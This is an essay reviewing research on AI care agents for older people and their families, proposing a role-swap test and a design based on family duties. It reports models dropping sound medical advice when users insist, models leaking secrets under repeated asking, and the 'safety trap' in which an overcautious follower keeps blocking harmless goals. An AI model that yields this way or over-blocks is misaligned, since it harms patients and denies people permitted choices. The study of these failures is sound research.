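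On average, the models were 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries, except for Japan, where they were 0.43 points less individualist. Jeripity Venkata infers that models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan. That may be true, but the comparison with the survey is shaky because the survey items covered subjects such as obedience, religion and divorce, and none measured what people think children owe ageing parents. The comparison between languages is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the survey.

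Because of these shifts, if the mother asks in Chinese whether the device should mention her fall, and her daughter asks the same question in English, each could get an answer that favours her without knowing that the other had heard something different. Better translation wouldn't solve this problem.

### The same request from a parent or a child

CareDistance, from *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), is the test closest to the situation of the widow's family. It measures whether a model acting as a doctor will abandon good advice because the user wants something worse. The 112 cases about older people each have two versions, one in which the patient asks and one in which an adult child asks on the patient's behalf. Both versions have the same medical facts and the same inferior option, and the user keeps asking for that option for up to five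 turns.

Seven models gave in to insistent patients and insistent children at about the same rate. When their advice was appropriate at first, it had become inappropriate by the fifth turn in 45.3% of conversations with an insistent patient and 44.7% with an insistent child, compared with 14.5% and 15.2% when the patient or child expressed no preference. Insisting added about 30 percentage points in both cases. The increase was 1.3 points larger for the patient, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 points smaller to 7.1 points larger.

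The increase of 30 points may be an overestimate. In a sample of conversations, insisting added 20.0 and 16.7 points according to two medical trainees, but 46.7 according to the automatic judge. The comparison between patient and child is probably more reliable, because the same judge scored both.

Mishra and colleagues count yielding as a failure in both cases, but the cases differ morally. A woman with decision-making capacity has the right to refuse a walking frame, even for bad reasons, but her son has no right to refuse it for her. Someone who believes in role obligations would want the model to distinguish the two cases, and so would someone who thinks the patient's preferences should settle her care. The models seem to have yielded to whoever was talking, following neither principle.

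When a child was pressing for the worse option, only 14.1% of the responses examined asked about the patient's wishes or advised checking them. The researchers examined one response from each conversation, so a model might have asked earlier. In the children's cases, adding an instruction that the patient comes first reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failures from 64.8% to 48.4%.

CareDistance has one speaker per conversation, so the model never has to choose between a mother and her son. No published test seems to present the same model with conflicting wishes from an old person and their adult child. *InvisibleBench* (2025) checks the safety of AI for carers with scripted conversations in English, and *ElderBench* (2026) tests whether software that operates a phone understands how older people phrase requests. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) includes a dilemma about lying to one's mother to ease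 her distress, but the model's answer addresses only the child. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) has a vignette about a daughter who wants to pay an agency instead of dividing her relatives' care at a yearly family gathering. Models have to list the vignette's morally relevant features but not decide what she should do.

Results from general collections of dilemmas suggest that models would disagree on such a test. *C-VARC* (2025) contains dilemmas built from Chinese social rules, some of them about families. At least two models chose differently on 65.4% of 10,998 dilemmas. The answer a family gets may therefore depend on which company's model its device uses.

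### A role-swap test

A direct test could use the case of the widow's fall and vary who asks the device about her night and what each person wants. The experiment would make two comparisons.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The caller is her daughter, her son, a neighbour or a paid carer | What the widow and the caller want, how strongly, and what the caller could do to help |
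| Preferences | The widow wants silence, doesn't mind, or wants the caller to know; the caller is anxious or calm | The widow and her daughter |

Let T(r, s) be the share of conversations in which the model tells a caller with role *r* about the fall when the two people's wishes are *s*. Then:

Role effect = T(daughter, s) − T(neighbour, s)

Preference effect = T(daughter, openness) − T(daughter, silence)

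A model that acts only on preferences should have a role effect of zero, because the daughter and the neighbour want the same things equally strongly. A model that follows role obligations should treat them differently somewhere, but not necessarily in whom it tells about a harmless fall, since that is largely up to the widow. The test therefore also needs to score whom the model asks to visit or fit a handrail, and whom it lets decide whether she sees a doctor. If role obligations work as Keller and Sommers describe, the role effect should be largest for the visit. It should be zero for the decision about the doctor, because the widow has capacity and the decision is hers whoever calls. A model that let the daughter decide because she is the daughter would be giving her role weight it shouldn't have.

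The main difficulty is that a model may infer preferences from roles. If it is told that the caller is the widow's daughter, it may assume that the widow secretly wants her to know. The script should rule this out, for instance by having the widow say that she would mind just as much if her daughter found out as if her neighbour did. The researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to estimate how much each person wants the news to get out. If its estimates still differed by role, they couldn't treat the role effect as evidence that the model was responding to duties.

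Several variations would make the results more useful. The neighbour could pay for the device in half the cases, to separate the effect of family ties from that of money. The fall could be her third that week, which would make silence more dangerous. The caller should keep asking for at least ten rounds, because models in Muses-Bench became worse at keeping secrets over that length. Korean and Chinese writers should create their own versions instead of translating English ones.

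For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between telling the daughter 60% of the time and the neighbour 50% of the time, researchers would need about 390 independent conversations for each. These conversations would need to cover many different scenarios, because results from a single repeated story might depend on a detail of that story. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), an exploratory study of dementia care, used one clinical scenario and five repetitions for each combination of model and prompt, and rightly describes its findings as preliminary.

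A role effect alone wouldn't show that a model's responses reflect family duties. The model might request a visit from the daughter because children owe their parents company, or because its training data contains many daughters who do the nursing. Replacing her with a son who lives just as near and is just as free would help distinguish these explanations. If the model requests visits from the daughter much more often than from the son, it has learned who usually does the care work rather than who has a duty to do it.

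## What a care agent aligned with family duties would have to do

Nobody seems to have built a care agent that follows family duties, so the design below is a proposal. Some of its parts come from published research on robots and dementia care, but the combination is a new synthesis that nobody has tested. It relies only on the weak claim that roles create duties that preferences do not. It has seven requirements:

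1. Learn how the family divides care by asking the old person first, and never infer it from nationality.
2. Record separately, for each person, what they owe, what they may know and what they may decide.
3. Fix a few protections that no role can override.
4. If the old person seems to be making a mistake, tell her so and go on helping her. Except in an emergency, disclose things to others only on terms she agreed beforehand.
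5. If she loses capacity, move authority one decision at a time.
6. Prompt relatives to act instead of acting for them.
7. Let everyone concerned challenge the record, and let someone outside the family check it.

### Asking the old person first

Adult children often set up these devices, so a device can easily learn a family's arrangements from the wrong person. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Meals on Wheels clients and their families. Most of the adult children expected to involve their parents very little in decisions about sensors and cameras, and they underestimated how much their parents could understand. *“Let’s Talk Tech” in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024) describes a widespread misperception that people with mild to moderate dementia can't or don't want to take part in decisions about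 their care.

Berridge's team built a web application, Let's Talk Tech, that someone with mild Alzheimer's disease and a family carer work through together. It explains the main risks and benefits of location tracking, indoor sensors, web cameras and companion robots, and offers alternatives to each. It then records whether the person with Alzheimer's wants each technology, refuses it or accepts it on conditions, and the pair can edit the answers later. Of 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 finished. Carers knew their partner's preferences better afterwards (Berridge 2024, *Let's Talk Tech*). But 28 of the 29 pairs were couples, so the pilot provides little evidence about a mother and daughter who disagree.

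A care agent could begin with a similar conversation, held with the widow alone. It could ask whom she would ring at night, what she would want each of her children to hear, and what she fears would happen if they heard it. It would speak to her relatives next. The son can owe his mother visits without agreeing that he does, but he should confirm that he keeps his phone on at night before anyone relies on him. Relatives may also notice risks she doesn't. In interviews for *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026), younger carers worried more about privacy than older people did, and the paper recommends getting consent from both.

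The best time to ask is before she needs help, though that is when she is least likely to want the conversation. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of possible care agents to 16 healthy older adults and nine people with memory problems and their carers. Many of the healthy group resisted, and some worried that adopting such an agent would make dementia more likely. A 71-year-old man said of unpaid bills, "You could forget sometimes, but I don't forget". Several participants with memory problems, and their carers, thought people should adopt an agent before their memory declined. A family could start with little more than a list of whom to call and add to it later.

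### Three entries for each person

The second requirement turns the distinction between owing, knowing and deciding into a record. For the widow's family, it might look like this after the first conversations:

| Person | Owes | May know | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | Some openness about serious danger | Everything the device stores or sends about her | Her care, home and money |
| Daughter | Regular contact and a share of the costs | Falls that meet the agreed terms | Nothing on her mother's behalf |
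| Son | Visits, and help at short notice | What he needs to know when the device calls him | Nothing on his mother's behalf |
| Home aide, if the family hires one | The agreed tasks, during paid hours | Whatever those tasks require | How to do her own work safely |

Only the family can fill in the middle two columns properly. The entries under "owes" are the most disputable, and the device should use them only to decide whom to ask for help. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, quote a proposal by Murphy and Woods to replace Asimov's law that robots must obey people. Under Murphy and Woods's law, a robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". This is a good principle, but a robot can't apply it until someone has written down what is appropriate for each role.

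The entries under "may know" have to distinguish between kinds of information. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults used a voice assistant for three days. Their comfort with sharing varied with the kind of data and who would receive it, and they were generally more comfortable with the assistant using their data than with clinicians or relatives seeing it. A single "share with family" switch therefore wouldn't capture what many people want.

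A separate program should hold this record and enforce it, because language models sometimes reveal secrets when someone keeps asking. When the daughter logs in on her phone, the program would give the model only the information her entry allows, so the model couldn't leak the rest, however upset she was or however often she asked. Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, propose a similar design, in which a household's agents have separate memories and ask for consent in conversation before information moves between them. They worked with 13 American parents and their teenage children, so the idea still needs testing with old people.

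Access control can lead the device to give false reassurance. If the model that talks to the daughter has no record of the fall, it may tell her that the night was fine. The model wouldn't be lying in the ordinary sense, but the company would have built a system that misled her. The device should therefore never tell someone that a night was uneventful unless that person is entitled to know about incidents such as falls. A phone login identifies the daughter fairly well, but in the living room the device has to tell voices apart. If it can't identify a voice with confidence, it should treat the speaker as a stranger for anything private, but it should respond to anyone who calls for help.

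### Protections no role overrides

Some protections should hold whatever the record contains. The device doesn't lie to anyone, and it gets emergency help when someone's life is in danger. The safeguards against abusive relatives also apply in full, including a private way to reach outside help and a ban on using the device to confine her.

These protections carry risks. In one of Chang and colleagues' storyboards, a man with memory impairment heads for the front door while his wife is out shopping. The device locks the door and sends his wife a message. Under the protections proposed here, the device could talk to him and alert his wife or a neighbour, but it couldn't lock him in alone, because he couldn't escape a fire. Sometimes he would get out and come to harm. A family that can't accept that risk needs a person in the house, and shouldn't use a lock to avoid paying for one.

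Someone could also abuse the exception for emergencies. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, warns that if a system can disobey instructions, people may exploit that ability to get around its safeguards. A son might say that his mother isn't answering her phone and that he urgently needs to hear what she said last night. The device should speak to her and call an ambulance if she doesn't reply. It shouldn't open her record to him, because her claim to help in an emergency doesn't entitle him to her conversations.

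Ordinary code can handle most of this more reliably than a language model. A button that dials an ambulance should work even when the model is down, and a call to an abuse helpline should never appear in a log that relatives can open.

### Remonstrance and intelligent disobedience

Besides obeying or overruling the widow's request for silence, the device could do what a child may do in the Confucian texts, which is to object respectfully, more than once, and go on serving. The closest idea in engineering is intelligent disobedience, which comes from guide dog training, where a dog learns to refuse to lead its handler into the road when a car is coming.

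Mirsky describes five steps for a machine deciding whether to follow a person's instruction. First, it has standing objectives, such as keeping the person safe. Second, it works out what the person wants now, and third, how they expect the instruction to achieve it. Fourth, it checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing objectives. Fifth, if there is a conflict, it mediates by asking a question, suggesting another plan or, as a last resort, overriding the person.

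The third step is the most useful for the widow. She probably has a reason for not telling her daughter about the fall. If she fears that her daughter will start talking about nursing homes, the device could offer to help her write a message that mentions the fall and makes clear that she intends to stay where she is.

Guessing at motives is risky, though. Paster and colleagues imagine Mohammed, a care home resident with breathing problems and depression, who asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag. The robot offers him chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants the cigarettes inside, declines, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues concede that the bag might contain only a phone, that their framework assumes Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, and that it offers no explicit guidance when several users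 have conflicting goals. Mirsky likewise recommends starting with teams whose members all want the same thing. This research therefore doesn't cover a mother and daughter who disagree about a fall.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) formalizes the idea and shows what can go wrong if only safety counts. It models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who obeys or refuses. The follower gets +1 for refusing a harmful action, −1 for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. If there is a safe route to the leader's goal, the two reach the goal when both play optimally. If there is none, they can end up in a "safety trap", where the follower keeps preventing harm and the leader never reaches her goal.

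Few worthwhile activities are completely safe for an 81-year-old. Suppose the widow wants to sit in her garden, which is down three steps, and the designers class the steps as harmful. The device is then rewarded whenever it stops her from going out, and isn't penalized if she spends the summer indoors. This is a good reason to limit the device to giving advice in ordinary life, so that she can hear its objection and go out anyway.

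Advice can also become nagging. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a robot whose owner says she will take her medicine and then doesn't. The robot can remind her again, log the missed dose or report her to a care worker. Reporting her subtracts 0.7 points from the autonomy score, and the *f*th reminder subtracts 0.1 × *f*, so the seventh reminder is scored as being as intrusive as reporting her. The designers chose these numbers themselves, but it seems right that each reminder intrudes more than the last. Two ethicists rated the results from 1 to 5, and one gave only a 2 to a robot that kept reminding someone about a medicine of minor importance. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, every version of the robot called the care worker after the first broken promise.

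A reasonable rule for the widow's device would be to object once at night and once in the morning, then say nothing more about it unless the facts change, for instance because she falls again. A developer could train the model on a written principle such as "say kindly why you think she is making a mistake, offer a way to put it right, and go on helping her". If the model fails, it will probably be by skipping the objection, which is the awkward part. Viranda and colleagues found that when their assistant departed from its instructions, it mostly left out required components and seldom did anything forbidden. The developer could catch this with a simple log of whether the device objected.

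The widow should settle the terms of disclosure while she is calm. A threshold would suit many people better than a rule that covers every mishap. One 69-year-old with memory problems told Chang and colleagues that if he got to the point of making mistakes frequently, "my children need to know". The message should be short, such as "Your mother fell last night and wasn't hurt". *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) reports that people can accept an AI agent passing on private information when the message stays general and avoids excessive detail.

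### Moving authority one decision at a time

Participants in a study by Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, expected a care agent to work for the old person at first and then gradually for the carers. The study interviewed 18 healthy older adults and ten in early cognitive decline, along with the carers of those ten. The healthy older adults wanted the agent to copy their own way of making decisions, while those in decline preferred it to copy their carers' way, partly because they worried about being a burden.

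Specifying a gradual shift of loyalty would be dangerous, even though the intention is humane. If the device works 60% for the daughter, nobody can tell whether it should pass on what her mother said last night. People who worry about being a burden may also give up more control than they need to. It would be better to keep the device loyal to the widow and hand over particular decisions as she loses the ability to make them. She might become unable to manage her medication in March and still be able to decide who visits her in December.

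The device shouldn't decide when a daughter takes over decisions about her mother's tablets. It may have useful evidence, such as a month of missed doses, but a doctor or another qualified person should assess the mother's capacity to make these decisions, and the record should change only after that. The daughter would then get authority over the tablets and nothing else. If the mother's confusion turned out to come from an infection and cleared up, the decisions would go back to her.

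The widow's earlier wishes should guide a decision even after it has passed to someone else. Some people with memory problems in the 2025 study by Chang and colleagues thought an agent that knew them well could speak up for them when they no longer could. The device could tell the daughter that her mother has always refused sleeping pills because they made her fall. It would then serve as a witness to her mother's wishes, much like relatives under Korea's law on life-sustaining treatment, and the daughter would still decide.

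### Prompting relatives and checking the record

Requests for help work best when they are small. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten Americans with cognitive decline, most of them on low incomes, and one informal carer for each. The pairs often relied on piggybacking, the researchers' term for adding a favour to a trip that someone is already making, and helpers described such requests as "nothing". One woman sometimes asked a friend who was going grocery shopping to withdraw or deposit money for her, because the shop was near the bank. Another rang her partner during his bike ride and asked him to pick something up from a shop on his usual route.

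A care agent could look for these overlaps. If the son drives past the chemist on Thursdays, the agent could ask the widow whether she would like him to collect her prescription, and send him the request if she agrees. This would give him an easy way to start doing his part without being lectured. The agent should also count how many requests it sends to each child, so that it doesn't send most of them to the daughter by default. It shouldn't count how often each child visits, because that would probably spoil the affection behind the visits.

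A care agent can also give relatives something to talk about. *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026) describes an agent that chats separately with a grandparent and a grandchild and passes some of each one's news to the other. Both had consented beforehand. The paper recommends finer control over what the agent shares before anyone uses it for more personal subjects.

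All of this depends on a record that may be wrong from the start or go out of date. Each entry should show who made it and when, and expire unless someone confirms it, perhaps every six months. The widow should be able to ask at any time what the device has sent about her and to whom. A relative who disputes an entry should get an answer from a person. Someone outside the family, such as a care manager, should audit a sample of disclosures and refusals, and any change that gives one relative more power. The auditor shouldn't read her conversations unless she agrees or there are signs of abuse, because the audit would otherwise become another form of surveillance.

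### The widow's fall under four policies

Suppose the widow agreed, when the device arrived, that it would tell her daughter by noon about any fall that caused an injury and any second fall within a week. She then has her one harmless fall and asks the device not to tell her daughter. The weighted sum below uses the earlier figures, where telling the daughter counts as a loss of 2 points for the widow and a gain of 3 for her daughter.

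| Policy | At night | When the daughter asks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the speaker | Promises silence | Tells her, since she is now the speaker | Breaks a promise within hours |
| Obey the payer | Treats the request as a guest's | Tells her whatever she wants to know | The widow has no privacy at home |
| Maximise a weighted sum | Can't promise anything | Tells her if the weights are equal (−2 + 3 = 1), but not if the mother's weight is over 1.5 times hers | The answer depends on weights that nobody can justify |
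| Follow role duties | Checks for injury, suggests telling her and offers to help | Neither reveals the fall nor calls the night fine | The daughter may not hear of the fall |

Under the fourth policy, the device gives the daughter the same reply every morning. It says that it reports only what she and her mother agreed, and offers to ask her mother to ring. Because the reply never varies, it can't reveal the secret. If noon passes without a report, the daughter can still infer that the device has detected no injury and no second fall that week, which is most of what she needs to know to look after her mother.

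Meanwhile, the device talks to the widow again before her daughter's usual call. She may have forgotten the fall because of her memory loss, so the device reminds her, asks whether she still wants to keep it to herself, and mentions that her daughter worries. It could also suggest that she ask her son, who lives nearby, to fit a handrail, since she needs one whether or not he hears why.

If the family had made no agreement, the device would behave in the same way that night and suggest making one afterwards. The case is harder if the widow had agreed to let it report every fall. She made that promise to her daughter, who has relied on it, so the device should keep to it. It would remind the widow of the agreement and give her until noon to tell her daughter first. After that it would send its one-sentence report. The widow could end the agreement from the next day, and the device would tell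 her daughter that the reports had stopped.

### A head injury, bank details and no children

Suppose the widow hit her head. A head injury can seem harmless at first and become dangerous hours later, and the blow may have affected her judgement. The device should urge her to speak to a doctor at once and offer to place the call. If she is confused or stops answering, it should call an ambulance whatever she said earlier. If she is clear-headed and still refuses, she has that right, but the device should keep checking on her through the night. Her agreement covers injuries, so the device would also tell her daughter without waiting for noon. It would also ring her son, who owes her help at short notice and can be at the door in ten minutes. A device that simply obeyed the widow would stay silent, while obeying the daughter who pays for it might lead only to a message left on her phone as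 she sleeps in another city.

Suppose the son asks for his mother's bank details and says she wants him to pay her bills. This may be true, but his entry gives him no say over her money, and the device shouldn't store her bank details. If she does want his help, she can arrange it with her bank, which has its own checks. If the device notices that she is sending him unusual sums, it should raise this with her when he is out of the room and offer her the private line to outside help. Some of the older adults who spoke to Chang and colleagues thought an agent should not be involved with money, because finances are a family matter. That view is sensible when the family is honest, but a dishonest son would benefit from it even more, because the agent would not raise unusual payments with his mother.

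A childless widow's record has blank entries for son and daughter. In the 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, people without children imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to hand control directly to it. Handing over control this way would give the device the most power where the fewest people could notice its mistakes. It would be safer to fill the gaps with people who accept the job. In five of the ten pairs that Lee and colleagues interviewed, the informal carer was a friend or neighbour. A friend who agrees to hold a key has taken on a real duty, though a narrower one than a daughter's. If nobody is available, the record should name a professional and leave the son and daughter entries blank.

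### Keeping the old person as the only principal

The strongest alternative is a simpler design that makes the widow the device's only principal and lets her delegate. She can let her daughter see reports of falls and her son order the shopping, and she can withdraw either permission whenever she likes. ElliQ's code comes close to this. The designer needs no theory of what sons owe, and a thieving son gets no access unless his mother grants it.

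Defenders of the rival approach can also use a broader idea of autonomy than being left alone. An's four dimensions of autonomy come from a review by the design researcher Miso Kim. Delegation supports the first three (decisions, goals and control) well. For example, a woman who can no longer drive still acts for herself when she sends her son to the shop.

In most situations the two designs would behave identically, because the role-based design also starts from the widow and leaves her decisions with her. They differ most clearly when she has promised to let the device report every fall, then falls at two in the morning and changes her mind. The preference-based design would let her cancel the permission, and her daughter would never find out. That respects her wish, but it also means her daughter can never take a morning without a report as evidence that her mother didn't fall. The role-based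 design would give the daughter that assurance, but only by overriding a capable woman's wish about her own fall on the night it happens.

Kim's fourth dimension, governing one's own conduct responsibly among other people, gives some support to the role-based design here because it includes being able to make promises that others can count on. A defender of the preference-based design could answer that the widow might choose a setting that stops her from cancelling at night. That would remove most of the difference between the designs, but she alone would decide whether to have the setting, even though her daughter would be relying on it.

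The designs also treat carers differently. Suppose the widow is lonely and tells the device to ring her daughter every hour through the night. A device that follows the widow's preferences has a reason to place the calls, though its maker may have told it to consider other people too. A role-based device's instructions would include limits on what a daughter owes her mother. It would ring the daughter in an emergency, and otherwise keep the widow company and suggest a call after breakfast. This protects the daughter's sleep and probably her patience. The drawback is that a machine would refuse to connect an old woman to her own child because of somebody's opinion about what daughters owe.

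Secrecy causes problems under both designs, but an agent aligned with individual preferences does less about them. Lee and colleagues describe an 86-year-old woman in a power wheelchair who needs her neighbours' help to get dressed every day. She leaves her front door unlocked to let them in, and hides all this from her son, who has a full-time job and three children. He is sometimes angry that she doesn't ring more often, and when he finds out about other things he tells her, "Well, mom, I could have done that easier!" Other people in the study cancelled appointments, put off baths and let their homes fill with clutter so as not to trouble anyone, which made them more likely to have to leave home eventually.

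A device with the woman as its only principal would keep her secret and might help her schedule the neighbours. A role-based device would also keep it, since she has capacity, but it would explain her son's side to her. It could point out that he seems to want to be asked, and that the unlocked door is dangerous. The first device could give the same advice for her own good, but the role-based device would give it even if she were managing well, because her son has some claim to share in her life. People who doubt that claim will find this intrusive.

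The role-based design is also harder to build. It needs more records and more judgement about disputed duties, and it gives relatives more ways to manipulate it. A company that can't yet check its models thoroughly should probably build the preference-based design first. It could then protect the daughter without taking much of a position on filial duty, by notifying her when reports stop and limiting how often the device can call on her.
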